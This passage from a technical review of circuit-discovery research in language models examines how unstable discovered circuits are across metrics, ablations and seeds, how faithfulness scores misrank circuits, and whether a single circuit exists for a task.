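Wu and colleagues also tested the circuit from the first of these prompts on the second. A singular verb is correct there, and the probability difference in its favour was 0.12 for the full model and −0.22 for the circuit. They conclude that the circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction. But in this test, every edge outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which requires a plural verb. The circuit may only have failed to change the model's answer from plural to singular.

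Training models with mostly zero weights, which other researchers have found gives smaller circuits, did not make the circuits for different templates more alike. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, these circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable dense one.

Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit, though each task would then have one circuit by definition. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing methods don't test whether the model processes all the examples in the same way, and can return only one circuit even if it doesn't.

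### The same task with different settings

Researchers also have to choose a metric, an ablation and a way of selecting edges. Méloux and colleagues varied several such choices at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, which gave 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges were in any of them, so the circuits largely excluded the same edges. The edges they included varied much more, with only 94 appearing in at least 30% of the circuits and only a handful in more than 80%.

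Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices on IOI in the same model:

- the scoring method
- the ablation
- the kind of corrupted prompt
- the metric
- the threshold
- the prompt wording
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median Jaccard index across pairs of circuits was 0.04.

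Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and in about 18% of all pairs, one circuit had 10 edges and the other had 10,000. The Jaccard index of such a pair cannot exceed 0.001, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

Mahale mainly wanted to know whether companies could use circuits in the technical documents that European Union law requires for high-risk AI systems. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it was mainly in early, middle or late layers and how large it was. The statements for two circuits differed 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in late layers.

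The study also varied how detailed the statement is, which it calls granularity. This use of the term is unrelated to nodes and edges. The least detailed version, which leaves out size, still differed in 57% of pairs, and the most detailed differed in 77%.

Among circuits of the same size, the real ones led to different statements 27% of the time and the random ones 42%. The search therefore finds some stable structure, but changing the settings still often changes the statement. Pooling all sizes makes random circuits matched in size look more stable than the real ones, with different statements only 68% of the time. This happens because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP in the model, so all such sets lead to the same statement.

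Mahale also reports a kappa of 0.015, which measures whether two circuits get the same prompts right, not whether they contain the same edges. Mahale takes the low value as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, unlike those that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. However, the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names, and two circuits with independent random answers have a kappa of about 0 whatever their structure. The largest circuits were about 95% accurate, so their low kappa means only that their few errors fell on different prompts.

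### Several good circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for circuits that differ. They used DiscoGP, a mask-based method that looks for a set of edges that can perform the task when all other edges are set to zero. They call such a set a sheaf. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with an added penalty for reusing its edges.

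On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt, yet they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits had Jaccard indices between 5.1% and 11.0%, and each circuit was right at least 91% of the time.

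Chen and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backup heads, arguing that both circuits are active when the model runs normally. However, when they removed the first circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. This may be because the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or because the remaining edges interfere once the first circuit is removed.

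Running the search 20 times on IOI gave circuits that averaged 928 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. The runs agree more than this overlap suggests, because an edge with a 90% chance of being in each circuit has just a 12% chance of being in all 20.

Other methods also gave varied circuits, but how much they varied depended on the test:

| Method | What changed between runs | Setting | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit |
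|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Order of heads within each layer | Corrupted activations | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC | Order of heads within each layer | Zero ablation | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning | Random starting point | KL divergence | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning | Random starting point | Loss based only on the right answer | 35 | 644 |

EAP has no random starting point to vary, so Chen and colleagues changed only the people's names in the prompts. The circuits still differed, and they overlapped less as more edges were selected.

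One circuit of just three edges was right on 86.7% of IOI prompts. It runs from the token vectors to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. That head is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally make the right answer less likely. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head probably attends equally to every token. It would then lower the repeated name's score about twice as much as the other name's, leaving the right answer with the higher score. If so, this circuit solves the task differently from the full model.

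### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

When several circuits are available, researchers usually choose the most faithful one. Geng and colleagues tested whether choosing this way finds the circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour. They compared only circuits of equal size, so none had an advantage from containing more of the model.

Each circuit got two scores. Its faithfulness was the negative of its average KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts. Its held-out agreement was the share of 100 other prompts on which it gave the same answer as the full model, even if that answer was wrong. For Greater-Than, an answer counted instead if the year was later than the start year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher held-out score has the lower faithfulness.

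Geng and colleagues randomly replaced some of the edges or heads in the published circuits, keeping the size the same. With resampling ablation, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. With zero ablation on Greater-Than, it misranked 53.4%. No search method had produced the edited circuits, so the errors came from the evaluation.

They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a version of Subnetwork Probing that masks edges, with 30 random seeds for each method and task. These results combine IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym prediction. The figure in brackets is how far the preferred circuit's held-out score fell below the other circuit's, in percentage points, averaged over the misranked pairs.

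| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

With resampling, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The rates were lower for models with built-in circuits, at 2.5% to 16.2%. Using logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence did not solve the problem.

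Most of these mistakes are small, so faithfulness is better at rejecting bad circuits than at choosing between two good ones. With resampling, the worse circuit was only one or two points behind on average, and some of those differences are probably chance, given 100 test prompts. Geng and colleagues made 15,948 comparisons of this kind across the three ablations. All three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of them, and it was at least five points behind in only 144 of those.

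The held-out test is also not neutral, because it uses resampling ablation itself. The "better" circuit is the one that matches the model's answers when everything outside it has activations from other prompts. The high misranking rates for mean and zero ablation therefore partly reflect how those methods differ from resampling ablation. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit could match every answer without being the mechanism the model uses.

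They blame the errors on what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it, so a circuit may score higher on faithfulness because it handles unusual inputs well. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the worse circuit was at least half a point behind and the error appeared on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the full model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and recalculated faithfulness, trying up to 50 selections of connections.

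In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough, typically the excluded inputs of a single node. This is good evidence that the ablated signals contribute to the errors. Restoring them is less convincing as a way to correct the rankings, because the search was given the correct ranking in advance, and the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

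### Is there a single circuit to find?

A behaviour may have no single circuit behind it, or it may have one that current tests cannot identify. The best evidence against a single circuit comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained such networks on simple logical functions, tested every candidate circuit, and found several that reproduced the same behaviour. Neither a poor search nor a small sample of prompts can explain this result.

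*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) ran a similar test on pretrained language models, trying every subset of a chosen group of neurons. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This suggests the number of alternatives varies from prompt to prompt.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. If edges contribute roughly additively to the answer, many different sets of edges will have nearly the same total, just as 3 and 1 add up to the same as 2 and 2. Small differences between totals don't matter as long as the right answer still scores highest, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the size of the model.

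Stricter tests produce more similar circuits, which is the best evidence that the tests are at fault. When Edge Pruning's IOI circuits had to match the full model's probabilities instead of only getting the answer right, the lowest Jaccard index between any two of them rose from 0.064 to 0.340. The three-edge circuit also suggests that a circuit can pass a test based on accuracy and zero ablation by using a mechanism the full model doesn't use. Méloux and colleagues, whose own results could support either view, caution that a unique circuit may exist even when the circuits found are unstable, because sampling noise and errors in the scores can also cause instability.

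Agreement depends partly on whether a circuit must be sufficient or complete. If heads A and B can each do the same job, either one alone is sufficient, but only the circuit containing both is complete in the sense that Wang and colleagues use. Given the results from tiny networks, it is unreasonable to expect only one sufficient circuit. Those results don't rule out a unique complete circuit, but completeness is much harder to test.

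### Reporting how often an edge is selected

Instead of giving one verdict, a researcher can report how often each edge is selected under different settings. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs, whose edges connect features instead of heads and describe a single prompt. CIRCUS builds the graph once and then prunes it with several combinations of thresholds. If *B* is the number of combinations and *E*⁽ᵇ⁾ is the set of edges that survive combination *b*, an edge's score is the share of combinations in which it survives:

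$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\big[e \in E^{(b)}\big]$$

An edge is "core" if it survives every combination, "contingent" if it survives at least half but not all, and "noise" otherwise. For example, an edge that survives six of nine combinations has a score of 0.67 and is contingent.

If the combinations simply go from strict to lenient, the score adds no information beyond the ranking. For example, if they keep the top 100, 200 and 400 edges of the same ranking, the core is always the top 100. CIRCUS avoids this by combining a strict threshold for nodes with a lenient one for edges, and vice versa.

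In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least once. Parekh then patched in activations from a prompt with a different answer to see how far the output moved towards that answer. On 20 prompts, patching the core's nodes moved the output 57% as far as patching every node that survived at least one combination, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes.

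Parekh describes an edge's score as how frequently it survives pruning within the chosen settings. A score of 0.67 therefore does not mean that the edge has a 67% chance of belonging to the true circuit, and adding more lenient combinations of settings would raise the score without any new evidence about the model. Even an edge that scores 1 may not belong to the circuit, because every combination prunes the same graph. If that graph overestimates the edge's effect, the edge may survive every time.

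The frequency also doesn't measure importance. In one of Parekh's analyses, its rank correlation with the effect of ablation was only 0.29. Redundancy would also be a problem for frequencies calculated over separate searches. If components A and B do the same job and each search keeps one of them at random, each will have a frequency of about 0.5. The core would then contain neither, even though every circuit needed one of them.

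*Certified Circuits* (2026) also leaves out uncertain components, but adds a statistical guarantee. It certifies a component as in or out only if, with a chosen level of confidence, the decision would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. The guarantee covers only changes to the dataset, so a different ablation or scoring method could still give a different circuit.
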